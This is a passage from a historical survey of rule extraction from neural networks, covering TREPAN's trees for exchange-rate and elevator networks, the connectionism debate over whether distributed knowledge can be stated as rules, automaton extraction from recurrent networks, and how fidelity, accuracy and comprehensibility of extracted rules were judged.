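On 216 later trading days, the network predicted the direction correctly 61.6% of the time, TREPAN's tree 60.6%, and an improved version of ID2-of-3 59.3%. C4.5 was correct 52.8% of the time, the same as assuming that yesterday's movement would continue. *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, a journal article about this experiment, concludes that the extracted tree is as accurate as the network and that trees learned directly from the data are not. The test was too small to support the second conclusion. TREPAN's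 lead over the improved ID2-of-3 was three days out of 216, and Craven found none of the differences significant at the 5% level.

The difference in size was much clearer. TREPAN's tree had five tests with 14 conditions, while the improved ID2-of-3's had 78 tests with 303 conditions. But TREPAN's tree agreed with the network on only about 80% of days, and adding more tests hardly helped. Craven attributes this to the network often predicting a change close to zero, so that a tiny difference could turn "up" into "down". The tree captured larger movements better, and trading on its predictions would have earned about the same profit as trading on the network's.

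The other network controlled elevators in a simulated ten-storey building with four cars. Crites and Barto had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards or penalties that follow. Here the penalty was the passengers' squared waiting time. After 60,000 simulated hours, the network did better than the best conventional control programs. It estimated the value of stopping at the next floor and of continuing, and chose the action with the higher value.

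Craven recorded 16,623 of these decisions during a period when passengers were only travelling down. TREPAN turned them into a tree with four tests and 14 conditions. Only one of the tree's five leaves is "stop", and a car heading up to any floor from the second to the ninth never reaches that leaf. The tree made the same choice as the network in 89.4% of new situations of this kind, and in 90.8% and 91.9% when some passengers were also travelling up. Most disagreements occurred where the network gave the two actions almost equal values.

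The tree appears to have captured the network's main policy, but Craven did not use it to control the elevators. A controller's choices affect the situations it faces next, so even if only a small share of the tree's choices differed from the network's, they could lead to situations that the network would have avoided.

### Using the weights to guide the learning

A learner that ignores the weights may use many queries on inputs that hardly matter. The eclectic method DEDEC (1994) avoids this by first using the weights to rank the inputs. According to Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, DEDEC is meant to find the least information by which the network distinguishes a case from others.

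The program groups similar cases with a nearest-neighbour method and passes only their important inputs to the rule learner. If three of ten yes-or-no inputs matter, the learner handles eight combinations instead of 1,024.

The rules depend on a correct ranking of the inputs, but large weights don't always mean a large effect. Suppose an input feeds two identical hidden units with a weight of 5 each, and these units feed the output with weights of 3 and −3. The two effects cancel, but a ranking based only on the size of the weights would put this input near the top.

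Other eclectic methods learn a description of each unit. Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, used C4.5 to learn a tree for every hidden and output unit from the activations on the training cases, then combined the trees and simplified the result. The network had to be trained with a very steep sigmoid so that its units behaved like switches, which again excluded most existing networks.

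Al Iqbal also objects to methods like TREPAN, arguing that learning a tree from a network means learning the same thing twice, the second time from a network that makes mistakes, so one might as well learn the tree from the data. Craven and Shavlik's results partly rebut this, since their extracted trees were more accurate than trees learned from the data. The objection also doesn't account for people who want to check a network already in use, because a tree learned only from the data doesn't describe that network, however good the tree is.

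### Artificial cases and real ones

Querying single cases made extraction faster and more general, but it could not prove that the result always agreed with the network. TREPAN can treat a leaf as finished after 52 matching cases, even though the leaf may cover millions of possible inputs. The tree's quality therefore depends on which cases the program happened to try.

Even systematically chosen queries can mislead. RULENEG, a 1994 method that Duch outlines, takes a case, reverses one input at a time, and adds that input to the rule if the network's output changes. If a network outputs y when x1 or x2 is on, and both are on in the chosen case, reversing either one alone changes nothing, so the method would leave both out and produce a rule with no conditions. Reversing both together would change the output and reveal the error.

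Craven removed TREPAN's artificial cases to test how much they helped. Without them, fidelity was clearly lower on the heart disease, promoter and English pronunciation tasks. Removing them made little difference on the protein-coding and voting tasks. The protein-coding training set was probably large enough already.

On a sixth problem, diagnosing faults in local telephone lines, the artificial cases lowered TREPAN's fidelity to the model, a group of 20 networks that decided jointly. Fidelity was 89.3% with artificial cases and over 95% without them. Craven attributes this to the many known dependencies between the features. TREPAN draws the features separately, so it can combine values that never occur together on a real telephone line. The networks still return answers for such cases, and TREPAN then uses tests to describe those answers. Drawing all values with equal probability made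 the results much worse on this problem. TREPAN can also estimate the frequencies separately for different parts of the tree, which should capture some of the dependencies, but this brought no visible improvement on any of the six problems.

Features in medical data often depend on each other, so a program that draws age, sex and pregnancy separately will eventually produce impossible cases, such as a pregnant man of 80. Craven suggested replacing the simple frequencies with a model of these dependencies. Where possible, it is better to use real cases whose correct answer is unknown. A hospital may have thousands of records without a confirmed diagnosis, and these are as useful as any others because the network supplies the label. Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws published ANN-DT in 1999. As Duch describes it, the program creates new cases close to the training cases, has the network classify them,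 and grows a tree from the results.

Relying on realistic cases carries a different risk, which is that TREPAN may miss rare errors because it concentrates on common cases by design. Suppose 1% of patients have a condition that the network wrongly treats as harmless, and the tree classifies all of them correctly. Their disagreement adds only 0.01 to the score of their leaf, so TREPAN may never expand it, and the finished tree could have 99% fidelity without showing the network's most dangerous mistake. Craven points out that a user can also fix some features, such as the presence of asthma, and extract a tree for those patients alone, but the user has to know which patients to ask about.

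## Whether distributed knowledge can be stated as rules, 1988 to 2018

Every extraction method described so far assumes that rules, a tree or something similar can express what a trained network has learned. Cognitive scientists were already arguing about this in 1988, when the first extraction methods appeared, in their debate over connectionism, which models the human mind with networks of simple units. In older models, the mind manipulated symbols according to rules, much as MYCIN did. If networks were the better model, either the rules were somewhere in the network or they had only ever been a rough description of thinking.

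### Rules as an approximation

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) argued that rules describe intuitive thinking only roughly. He accepted that people sometimes follow rules consciously, as a beginner in physics does. Written rules have the advantage that many people can use them, check each other's conclusions and apply them with little experience. Critics of black boxes wanted much the same from a medical program. But an expert's intuition does not need these advantages, and Smolensky saw no reason to expect it to consist of rules.

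Smolensky hypothesized that intuition relies on distributed representations, in which no single unit stands for a concept such as "coffee". If so, exact laws hold only for units and weights, and a description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. He compared the conceptual description to classical mechanics, which works very well for large objects but only approximates quantum mechanics.

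A network that Smolensky built with Riley shows how convincing the approximation can be. It answers questions about one electrical circuit, such as how the voltages change if a resistance increases. Some units represent whether each quantity rose, fell or stayed the same, and each of the others represents a combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. The designers set the connections by hand. No unit contains Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance. As the units update hundreds of times, groups of them settle on parts of the answer in essentially the same order as a rule-based program would fire its rules.

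The network always answers a well-posed question correctly if it has unlimited time, as if Ohm's law were written inside it. When the information it receives is contradictory, it satisfies as many constraints as it can, and may violate Ohm's law as a result. An extraction program that tried only well-posed questions would return the law with perfect fidelity but miss these exceptions.

Smolensky called each connection a soft constraint because other connections can override it. In the five-input unit described earlier, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a threshold term of −9, switching on x1 and x2 gives a sum of 1, so the output is on. Switching on x5 as well lowers the sum to −3 and turns the output off, and adding x3 brings the sum back to 1 and turns the output on again. Yet a one-line rule describes this unit exactly, so soft constraints alone don't make exact rules impossible. Smolensky's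 case depends more on distributed representation, because exact rules about a large network would refer to units that don't match any concept people use.

Smolensky still saw value in looking for rules. He thought an important job of the theory was to find out where the symbolic approximation holds and why. He also worked with McMillan and Mozer on the weight templates described earlier, which pushed units towards exact rules during training.

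### Whether networks can explain structured thought

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, also published in 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that networks leave out a basic property of thought, systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. This is easy to explain if the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts, as a speaker builds both sentences from the same words. In a network with one node for each thought, having the first node does not imply having the second. A designer could include both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that connectionists would still have to explain why nature produces only minds that have both.

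*Systematicity redux*, a later paper, states the resulting dilemma: a network that cannot explain systematicity is an inadequate theory of the mind, and a network that explains it by implementing a symbolic "language of thought" is no alternative to the symbolic theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks as implementations. They pointed out that a conventional computer is also physically a network of switching elements, although its programs operate on symbols.

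Smolensky answered that distributed patterns have parts, but that the parts vary with context. The pattern for "cup with coffee" contains a part that roughly corresponds to coffee, but it differs somewhat from the coffee part in another phrase. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a rough resemblance was not enough for reasoning. "Turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) disputed the premise that connectionists reject structured representations, since many had tried to build them into networks.

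Rule extraction could not have settled this dispute. Fodor and Pylyshyn emphasised that a symbolic machine need not store its rules, because a designer can wire the entire program into the hardware. Only the data, such as the structure of a sentence, must be explicit. A network without readable rules is therefore no evidence against their theory. The rules that researchers extracted in the 1990s would not have helped the other side either. In "if x1 and x2 and not x5, then y", each condition is a label without parts. If x1 stood for "John loves the girl", the rule would imply nothing about "the girl loves John".

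McCloskey argued in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they can help researchers develop theories. For example, training a network to read words aloud does not by itself explain how reading works. Goldsmith (1998), responding to a later attack on connectionist models, also held that theories come from scientists, not models.

McCloskey's argument gives rule extraction a scientific purpose, since a psychologist can test the extracted rules. But a network's behaviour also depends on choices that are not part of any psychological theory, such as the number of hidden units and the learning algorithm. Rules from a single network may reflect these choices, so a psychologist would want to see the same rules emerge from several networks trained in different ways.

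### Existence, length and mechanism

People who say that a network's knowledge "can be stated as rules" may mean that an equivalent set of rules exists, that a short one exists, or that the rules describe how the network computes its answers.

If a network has a finite number of possible inputs, rules that describe its behavior always exist, because one could list every input with its output. Neither Smolensky nor Fodor and Pylyshyn needed to deny this.

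Whether a short set of rules exists depends on the network and on the kind of rule allowed. Suppose a network's output is on when an odd number of its 20 inputs are on. Changing any one input changes the output, so every conjunctive rule has to mention all 20, and a complete set has 2^19 = 524,288 rules. One short sentence describes the whole function in English, and ten rules are enough with m-of-n conditions, one for each odd number from 1 to 19. The rule for three, for example, requires that at least three inputs are on but not at least four.

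Thrun's often-quoted remark that neural networks are "their own best description" is about the length of a description. Thrun made it at the end of the 1995 paper on validity interval analysis, next to the doubt about compact rules mentioned earlier, and added that rules might not suit the behaviour of complex networks at all.

The robot arm experiment from the same paper supports the remark. The network had only about 50 weights and thresholds, while even 10,000 rules did not cover all the joint positions, so the network was a much shorter exact description. But an engineer can't tell from 50 weights whether a given position is safe, and for many positions can tell immediately by using the simple rule about the second and third joints. Which description is better depends on whether the reader needs a complete one.

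A set of rules can also be short and exact without describing the network's mechanism. The small network used earlier to compare Gallant's and Thrun's tests has two hidden units and an output that is always on. The rule "y always holds" has perfect fidelity but includes neither hidden unit. It is enough to predict the network's output, but not to predict what would happen if one of the hidden units were removed.

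Unlike pedagogical methods, decompositional methods try to describe the network's mechanism, at least approximately. Fidelity cannot show whether they succeed, because it compares only the answers given by the rules and the network. It also cannot confirm Smolensky's view that rules stated in human concepts are always approximate. TREPAN's imperfect fidelity fits this view, but it may also have resulted from Craven and Shavlik's decision to keep the trees small.

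### Roy's objection to reading the weights

Roy (2000), in *On connectionism, rule extraction, and brain-like learning*, argued that rule extraction conflicts with the principles of connectionism. As Roy understood them, only individual units have access to connection weights, nothing outside the network can inspect those weights, and a network in use only takes inputs and returns outputs. A procedure that reads the weights and writes down rules therefore violates these principles. Roy wanted to change the connectionist framework rather than give up extraction, and proposed a theory in which some parts of the brain control others.

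Roy put the question to a conference panel in Como that July and published the replies in *Summary of panel discussion at IJCNN'2000 on the question* (2000). Giles answered that rules had been part of the field since McCulloch and Pitts's circuit-like models of the 1940s. Sun regarded connectionism as one of several methods and thought researchers could combine it with symbolic ones. Sharkey saw little reason to think that people extract rules from their own synapses, since they can't state the rules by which they ride a bicycle. Sharkey found it more plausible that any such rules would come from watching what the network does.

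The objection has force against a theory that people put their knowledge into words by reading it off their own connections, but it has little force in engineering. A hospital examining a diagnostic network is outside the network and can read its weights directly, although TREPAN can extract rules without them.

Sperduti's reply on the same panel was more useful for extraction. Sperduti said that asking for symbolic rules makes sense only if the network has learned a discrete function. Even then, the network may not encode the function in an easily readable way. Researchers had been studying such a case since the early 1990s, in which the correct description was discrete and known in advance.

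### Reading an automaton from a recurrent network

Regular languages are the sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. One example is the set of all strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row. Researchers trained recurrent networks on strings labelled as inside or outside such a language, then tried to recover the automaton from the trained networks.

Giles, Omlin and colleagues used networks with second-order weights, which multiply the activation of a state unit by that of an input unit:

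s_i(t+1) = σ(Σ_jk w_ijk s_j(t) x_k(t) + θ_i)

Here s_j(t) is the activation of state unit j after t symbols, and x_k(t) is 1 if the next symbol is symbol k and 0 otherwise. Only one x_k is 1 at a time, so each symbol in effect has its own set of weights for updating the network's state. An automaton similarly has a table of moves for each symbol, but the network's state can vary continuously.

To extract an automaton, the program divides the range of each state unit into q equal intervals, which gives q^n boxes for n state units. The program starts in the box that contains the network's initial state, feeds in each possible symbol, and records which box the network moves to. Each new box becomes a state of the automaton, and the program repeats the step from there until it finds no new boxes. A standard algorithm then merges states that behave identically. The researchers began with a small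 q and increased it until the automaton classified the training strings correctly.

A hypothetical network with one state unit shows why q matters. The unit's activation, s, starts at 0. Reading a 1 resets s to 0, and reading a 0 moves it halfway towards 1. One, two, three and four 0s in a row therefore take s to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375. The network accepts a string if s ends below 0.8, so it accepts strings that end in fewer than three 0s.

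With two intervals, 0.5 and everything above it share a box. The program first enters this box at 0.5, where the network accepts, and reading another 0 leads back into the same box, so the extracted automaton accepts every string. Three or four intervals produce the same error. With five intervals, the values 0, 0.5 and 0.75 each have their own box, all higher values share a fourth box, and the automaton is correct. With ten, the program finds five boxes, but two behave identically, and merging them gives the same four states.

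Omlin (1996) describes the reverse of extraction, inserting rules into a network before training. A researcher programs a few second-order weights so that the network starts with part of a known automaton. This shortened training roughly in proportion to how much of the automaton the researcher supplied. As with KBANN, researchers could then extract rules from the trained network.

### Kolen's objection

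Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that such automata could be illusions created by dividing up the network's states. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Extraction programs instead treated two states as the same if they were close together, but close states can lead to different outputs. In the invented network, 0.75 and 0.875 are closer together than 0 and 0.5, yet the network accepts at one of the closer pair and rejects at the other.

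Finer intervals solved the problem there, but they don't always. One of Kolen's examples is a system that doubles a number x between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the whole-number part. An observer records A if x is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C if it is higher. When x is 0.1, it becomes 0.2, so A follows A. When x is 0.2, it becomes 0.4, so B follows A. The system is deterministic, yet A seems to have two possible successors. Finer intervals don't help here, because each step stretches every interval to twice its width. Two values that start 0.001 apart are more than 0.5 apart after nine steps.

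Recurrent networks can behave in the same way. Kolen followed 1,000 starting points, all within a ball of radius 0.01, in a network with three state units. Their outputs began to differ at the seventh step, and after 50 steps the points had spread over all the states the network visits. An extraction program that follows only the first point to enter each box would record only one of that box's successors.

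Kolen's other argument is that the observer's choice of regions can change how complex a system appears. For example, an observer might check a white dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals, writing "r" if it is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. Each turn gives a run of r's and then a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. If the observer collects these runs from wheels turning at many speeds, no finite automaton can describe the collection, because it would have to store a count of r's that has no upper limit. A context-free grammar, the next more powerful kind of description, can describe it. If the observer adds a middle region, "c", each turn gives three runs of nearly equal length, and a context-free grammar cannot describe the collection either.

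This argument is weaker than the one about nearby states. The complexity comes from combining wheels of all speeds. According to Kolen, one wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different pairs of runs with two regions and at most seven triples with three regions. A finite automaton is always enough for a finite list of such runs. Someone who extracts an automaton is describing one network, not an unlimited collection. And in a network that classifies strings, the designer has already fixed the boundary between "accept" and "reject", so the observer isn't free to choose the outputs.

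The argument about nearby states shows that extraction can fail, but not how often it does. Kolen didn't describe the network with 1,000 starting points as having learned a language. Others had tried to prevent the problem through training. Zeng and colleagues made the state units switch between discrete values, and Das and Mozer built clustering into the training. Kolen questioned the value of discrete units for learning regular languages, since efficient algorithms for that task already existed. He cited one Angluin published in 1987.

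Kolen made an exception for engineers who want only the automaton. If they discard the network after extraction and test the automaton by itself, it doesn't matter whether the automaton describes the network. The exception doesn't cover anyone who plans to keep using the network and wants the automaton as evidence of what the network will do.

Some networks also learn languages that no finite automaton can describe exactly. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén agree that a recurrent network can reliably represent an automaton's states as regions, but show that networks can also learn to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages. One such language consists of strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. An automaton with ten states must be in the same state after two different numbers of a's between 0 and 10, so it can't tell how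 many b's should follow. An extracted automaton can therefore be correct for short strings but must fail on long ones.

### Learning the automaton from the network's answers

Jacobsson reviewed these methods in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2005) and found four steps common to most of them: dividing the state space, running the network to observe its states and outputs, building rules from the observed transitions, and simplifying the result. Kolen's objection concerns the first step, because a poor division affects the three steps after it.

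The CrySSMEx algorithm takes a more flexible approach. It ignores a network's weights and layout, and it assigns probabilities to the transitions in the machines it extracts. A region with two possible successors can therefore be represented as uncertain instead of being forced into a single move. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied a version of CrySSMEx to a network trained to predict language in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*.

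Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav went further in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018) by applying Angluin's algorithm to the network itself. The algorithm asks two kinds of question: whether a given string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. The network can answer the first kind, serving as an oracle. The algorithm uses these answers to decide which beginnings of strings lead to different states. For the invented network above, four beginnings and three continuations are enough:

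| Beginning | Nothing added | 0 added | 00 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 0 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 00 | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 000 | Reject | Reject | Reject |

No two rows are the same, so an automaton needs at least four states. Adding another 0 to the last beginning, or a 1 to any of them, repeats a row already in the table. The algorithm therefore proposes the correct four-state automaton without reading the value of s.

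Nobody can answer the second kind of question exactly, since there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues approximated the answer by dividing up the network's state space, as the earlier methods had. They compared the proposed automaton with the one this division implied. When the two classified a string differently, Weiss and colleagues ran the network on it. If the proposed automaton was wrong, the string became a counterexample for the algorithm to learn from. If the division was wrong, they refined it.

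This answers much of Kolen's objection. The algorithm defines states as automata theory does, separating two beginnings of a string only when some continuation makes the network classify the results differently. If the network recognises a regular language, that language has exactly one smallest automaton, however an observer divides the state space. A bad division can make the algorithm stop too early and miss a difference, but it can't add a state that the network's outputs don't require.

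The counterexamples were also useful for checking networks. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all the training and test strings correctly, but their program found other strings that the network misclassified. Such a string is valuable to someone who has to approve a network, even if the extraction never finishes, because running the network on it proves the error.

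Kolen's objection still applies where a network's behaviour isn't regular, because the algorithm can keep adding states forever. When Weiss and colleagues applied it to a network trained on balanced brackets, the successive automata handled increasingly deep nesting, but none could cover every depth. An automaton learned from a network's outputs also describes only the network's behaviour, and doesn't establish that the network contains anything corresponding to the automaton's states.

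Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, found some evidence that distributed knowledge can be stated as rules. Their method starts with a separate state for each prefix of the sample strings and merges states that appear equivalent. It recovered faithful automata from networks trained on all the Tomita languages, a standard set of seven small regular languages. Extraction worked better when training continued after the network had learned its language perfectly, which Merrill and Tsilivis attribute to the extra training compressing the network's internal states. At least in those networks, the separate states seem to have come partly from training and not only from how an observer divided the space of internal states.

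## How extracted rules were judged, 1995 to 2004

Researchers who extracted automata from recurrent networks usually knew the correct automaton in advance, but nobody knew the correct rules for a network that diagnosed heart disease. Researchers therefore needed another way to judge the rules they extracted from such a network. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed four criteria: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. According to Zhou, these were still the prevailing standard in 2004.

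### The four criteria

For a case x, let r(x) be the answer given by the rules, n(x) the network's answer and h(x) the correct answer. If P stands for the share of test cases, Zhou's definitions of the first two criteria are

fidelity = 1 − P(r(x) ≠ n(x))

accuracy = 1 − P(r(x) ≠ h(x))

Extraction is consistent if the rules from different training sessions classify the test cases the same way. Training usually starts from random weights, so two sessions on the same data can produce different networks. Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

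Two sets of rules can be consistent in this sense and still mention different conditions, which matters to a reader who wants to know what the network relies on. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, used a stricter measure. They extracted ten decision trees from one random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) that predicted diabetes, and counted how often two of the extracted trees had exactly the same test in the same position. With 2,000 artificial cases for each test, 52% of the positions matched on average, and with 20,000 cases, 67% did. An older method of growing trees from artificial cases reached only 22% and 25%.

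### How fidelity limits accuracy

Fidelity and accuracy are related. The rules can be right where the network is wrong, or wrong where it is right, only on cases where the two give different answers. These cases make up a share of 1 − fidelity, so

|accuracy of rules − accuracy of network| ≤ 1 − fidelity

For heart disease, Craven and Shavlik reported a network accuracy of 84.5% and a fidelity of 94.1% for TREPAN's tree, meaning that the tree and the network disagreed on 5.9% of patients. The tree's accuracy therefore had to lie between 78.6% and 90.4%, and it was 81.8%. Since there were only two possible diagnoses, either the network or the tree was right in every disagreement. Only the network was right for about 4.3% of all patients and only the tree for about 1.6%, which accounts for the 2.7-percentage-point difference in accuracy.

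The limit applies only if the researchers measure all three figures on the same cases. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity, because two models can make different mistakes. The NeuroLinear rules described earlier matched their network's 80% accuracy on new heart patients. Based on accuracy alone, their fidelity could have been anything from 60%, if the rules and the network were never wrong about the same patient, to 100%.

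Any two accurate models will also agree on many cases because both are often right. On the promoter problem, the network was right in 90.6% of cases and TREPAN's tree in 87.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would still have agreed on about 80% of cases. The tree's actual fidelity was only slightly higher, at 85.7%. For heart disease, the same calculation gives 72%, far below the actual 94.1%, so that tree reproduced much more of its network's particular behavior.

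### Agreement on the network's mistakes

An overall fidelity score is dominated by the cases that the network gets right. Towell and Shavlik also reported how often their extracted rules agreed with the network when it was right and when it was wrong. The same rates for TREPAN follow from its published accuracy and fidelity:

| Description | Problem | Cases | Agreement when network is right | Agreement when network is wrong |
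|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSET rules | Splice junctions | Training | 87% | 38% |
| MofN rules | Splice junctions | Training | 95% | 31% |
| SUBSET rules | Promoters | Training | 90% | 24% |
| MofN rules | Promoters | Training | 98% | 10% |
| TREPAN tree | Heart disease | New | 95% | 90% |
| TREPAN tree | Promoters | New | 90% | 40% |
| TREPAN tree | Protein coding | New | 95% | 58% |
| TREPAN tree | Voting | New | 97% | 83% |

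The MofN rules had higher overall fidelity than the SUBSET rules on both problems but reproduced fewer of the network's mistakes. This fits Towell and Shavlik's explanation that MofN removes chance patterns the network learned in training. Reproducing fewer mistakes barely lowered overall fidelity because the networks made few mistakes on their training examples. On splice junctions, the published rates imply a network error rate of about 3%. If the MofN rules had reproduced none of these errors, their fidelity would have been only about one percentage point lower.

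A network's mistakes are the most important cases for someone who has to approve it. Suppose a network divides 1,000 patients into two classes and is wrong about 50 of them, and that the extracted rules agree with it at the rates MofN achieved on promoters. Fidelity is then 93.6%, but the rules reproduce only five of the network's 50 mistakes and add 19 of their own. A physician who found every mistake the rules made would have a list of 24, including 19 that the network did not make. Running the network on those 24 patients would show which mistakes were its own, but its other 45 would remain hidden.

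TREPAN's heart disease tree did much better, sharing about 90% of the network's mistakes. Some of these mistakes were probably on patients who were ill but had healthy-looking test results, and almost any model would misclassify them. So the tree might still not reveal a fault specific to the network, such as a misleading pattern learned from a few patients.

### Extraction using networks and extraction for networks

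While working with Jiang and Chen on a program that extracted rules from a group of networks, Zhou noticed that fidelity and accuracy could conflict. One setting gave rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another gave rules with moderate fidelity and high accuracy. Zhou asked which setting a user should prefer.

Fidelity and accuracy conflict whenever the network is wrong about a case, because the rules cannot both match its answer and be correct. Rules with 100% fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy, so if a set of rules is more accurate than its network, raising its fidelity far enough must lower its accuracy. Rules that diagnosed every heart patient correctly would have had a fidelity of 84.5%, well below that of TREPAN's tree. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and suspected that its severity depends on the amount of training data and on how complicated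 the task and the network are.

Zhou answered that researchers had confused two goals. The goal of rule extraction *using* neural networks is an accurate, readable model. The network is only a tool for producing it, so fidelity should play no part in judging the rules. Rule extraction *for* neural networks is meant to help people understand the network itself, and accuracy should play no part in judging those rules. Rules that are more accurate than the network are even undesirable here, because they don't show how the network works. Consistency and comprehensibility matter for both goals.

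The distinction is sound, but fidelity can still help someone who only wants a good model, because measuring it, unlike measuring accuracy, does not require cases with known answers. A hospital with 300 confirmed diagnoses and 10,000 unconfirmed records could estimate the network's accuracy from the 300 and the rules' fidelity from the 10,000, then use the limit above to estimate the rules' minimum accuracy.

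Zhou also thought the field's main goal was to produce readable models, and that understanding networks was secondary. Zhou started from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's aim of giving networks some capacity for explanation, and inferred that researchers wanted accurate models that people could read. But this argument leaves out people who want to check a network already in use. Al Iqbal's objection to methods like TREPAN left them out too.

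Zhou's ranking describes the experiments mostly accurately. Towell and Shavlik compared the accuracy of their rules with that of four rival methods on new DNA sequences, but measured fidelity only on training examples. They wrote that rule extraction would have little value if it lost the network's advantage in accuracy, because it would then be simpler to use a method without a network. Setiono and Liu likewise judged their rules against decision trees, and all of this work served the goal of a readable model.

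Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on new cases, but they compared their method with C4.5 and ID2-of-3 on accuracy and size, and gave no fidelity figures for those programs' trees. Critics had complained that nobody could explain the networks in use, while the field's experiments mainly showed that networks could help produce good rules. Thrun's proofs about the robot arm, and Craven's later trees for an exchange-rate network and an elevator controller, came closer to explaining a particular network.

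### Counting rules and conditions

Researchers in the 1990s rarely asked anyone to read the rules they extracted. Towell and Shavlik called understandability "an ill-defined concept" and counted rules and conditions instead. The average MofN rule had slightly more conditions than the average SUBSET rule, and more of them were negated. Psychologists had found negated conditions harder to process, but Towell and Shavlik cited psychological research from 1956 and judged both kinds of rule to be well within human limits. They did not estimate how much harder a weighted condition is than a plain one, although many of their own rules contained weights.

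Craven and Shavlik also found comprehensibility "problematic to measure", and counted the tests in each tree and the conditions in those tests. For heart disease, TREPAN's trees had fewer tests than C4.5's but more conditions, so which program's trees looked simpler depended on the count used. They concluded that the extracted trees were as comprehensible as those of conventional programs. That conclusion assumes that a reader finds "at least 4 of these 10 conditions" about as easy as ten separate tests, which nobody had checked.

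Pazzani complained in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, according to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018). That paper adopts a testable definition, by which one model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases.

### What readers can do with rules and trees

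By about 2011, researchers had begun to test how easily people understood different kinds of models. Allahyari and Lavesson asked 50 students to compare pairs of models produced by three tree learners and three rule learners, and the students found trees easier to understand than rules. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues measured performance as well as opinion. Participants used decision tables, trees and rules to classify a case, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded how accurate, fast and confident their answers were. Participants did best with decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case. They were business students who had never used any of these formats, so the results may not hold for people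 who use them every day.

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues asked 69 people, both data mining experts and novices, 98 questions about decision trees. They varied the number of leaves from 3 to 11 and the branches at each test from 2 to 4. Participants classified cases, explained classifications, checked statements and looked for new patterns in the trees. The most important factor was the depth of the question, which is the number of tests on the path to the deepest leaf needed to answer it.

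The number of tests in a tree doesn't show how many of them each case must pass through. A tree with 15 yes-or-no tests, the largest that Craven and Shavlik allowed in their 1996 experiments, can be balanced so that every case passes through four tests, or it can be a single chain in which some cases pass through all 15. Piltaver and colleagues' result suggests that many questions about the chain would be much harder to answer. They proposed measuring a tree by the depths of its leaves, with a weight for each leaf.

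Bastani and colleagues found something similar when they compared a 31-node tree with a much shorter list of rules, both describing random forests that predicted diabetes. The 46 participants, graduate students with a background in machine learning, answered questions about the tree more accurately on average. When asked which part of the description applied to patients who took arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree, compared with 65% with the list. A rule in such a list applies only if none of the rules above it apply, so a reader who starts in the middle can easily go wrong.

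The choice of words also affects how easy a tree is to read. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (2023) describes an extraction program that uses an ontology, an organised list of the concepts in a field and how they relate. The program gives priority to tests that use more general concepts, and people understood the resulting trees better. Counting tests or conditions does not measure this improvement.

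### Rules that people like

People may also accept an explanation for reasons unrelated to how well they can use it. Fürnkranz and colleagues call this plausibility. For example, a rule that always predicts the most common class is easy to apply, but few people would accept it as an explanation. The researchers collected about 3,000 judgments from 390 people on rules from four subject areas. Participants showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the areas they preferred longer ones.

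Fürnkranz and colleagues connect this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed description more probable than a general one, even though adding detail can never make it more probable. Readers may therefore find longer rules more convincing even when those rules don't help them.

Experts also expect an effect to run in a particular direction. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which Pazzani and others found that experts more readily accepted rules that matched these expectations. The researchers changed a rule learner so that it ignored conditions that contradicted them. This restriction can improve a new model, but in a description of an existing network it could remove what a checker needs to see. The heart disease tree that Craven printed counted typical angina in the patient's favour, and a program with this restriction would have left that condition out.

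Preferences also differ between professions. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), people from finance and AI research read four descriptions of models for loans and fraud. All four were easy to understand at a basic level, with 92% to 100% of answers correctly identifying how a given condition affected the prediction. Finance and risk staff preferred a rule stating the direction of each effect in 57% of assessments and versions that assign points in 29%. AI researchers preferred the point versions in 72% and the directional rule in 18%. A developer who chooses the format they personally find most readable may therefore pick one that users like less.

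### From understanding the rules to predicting the model

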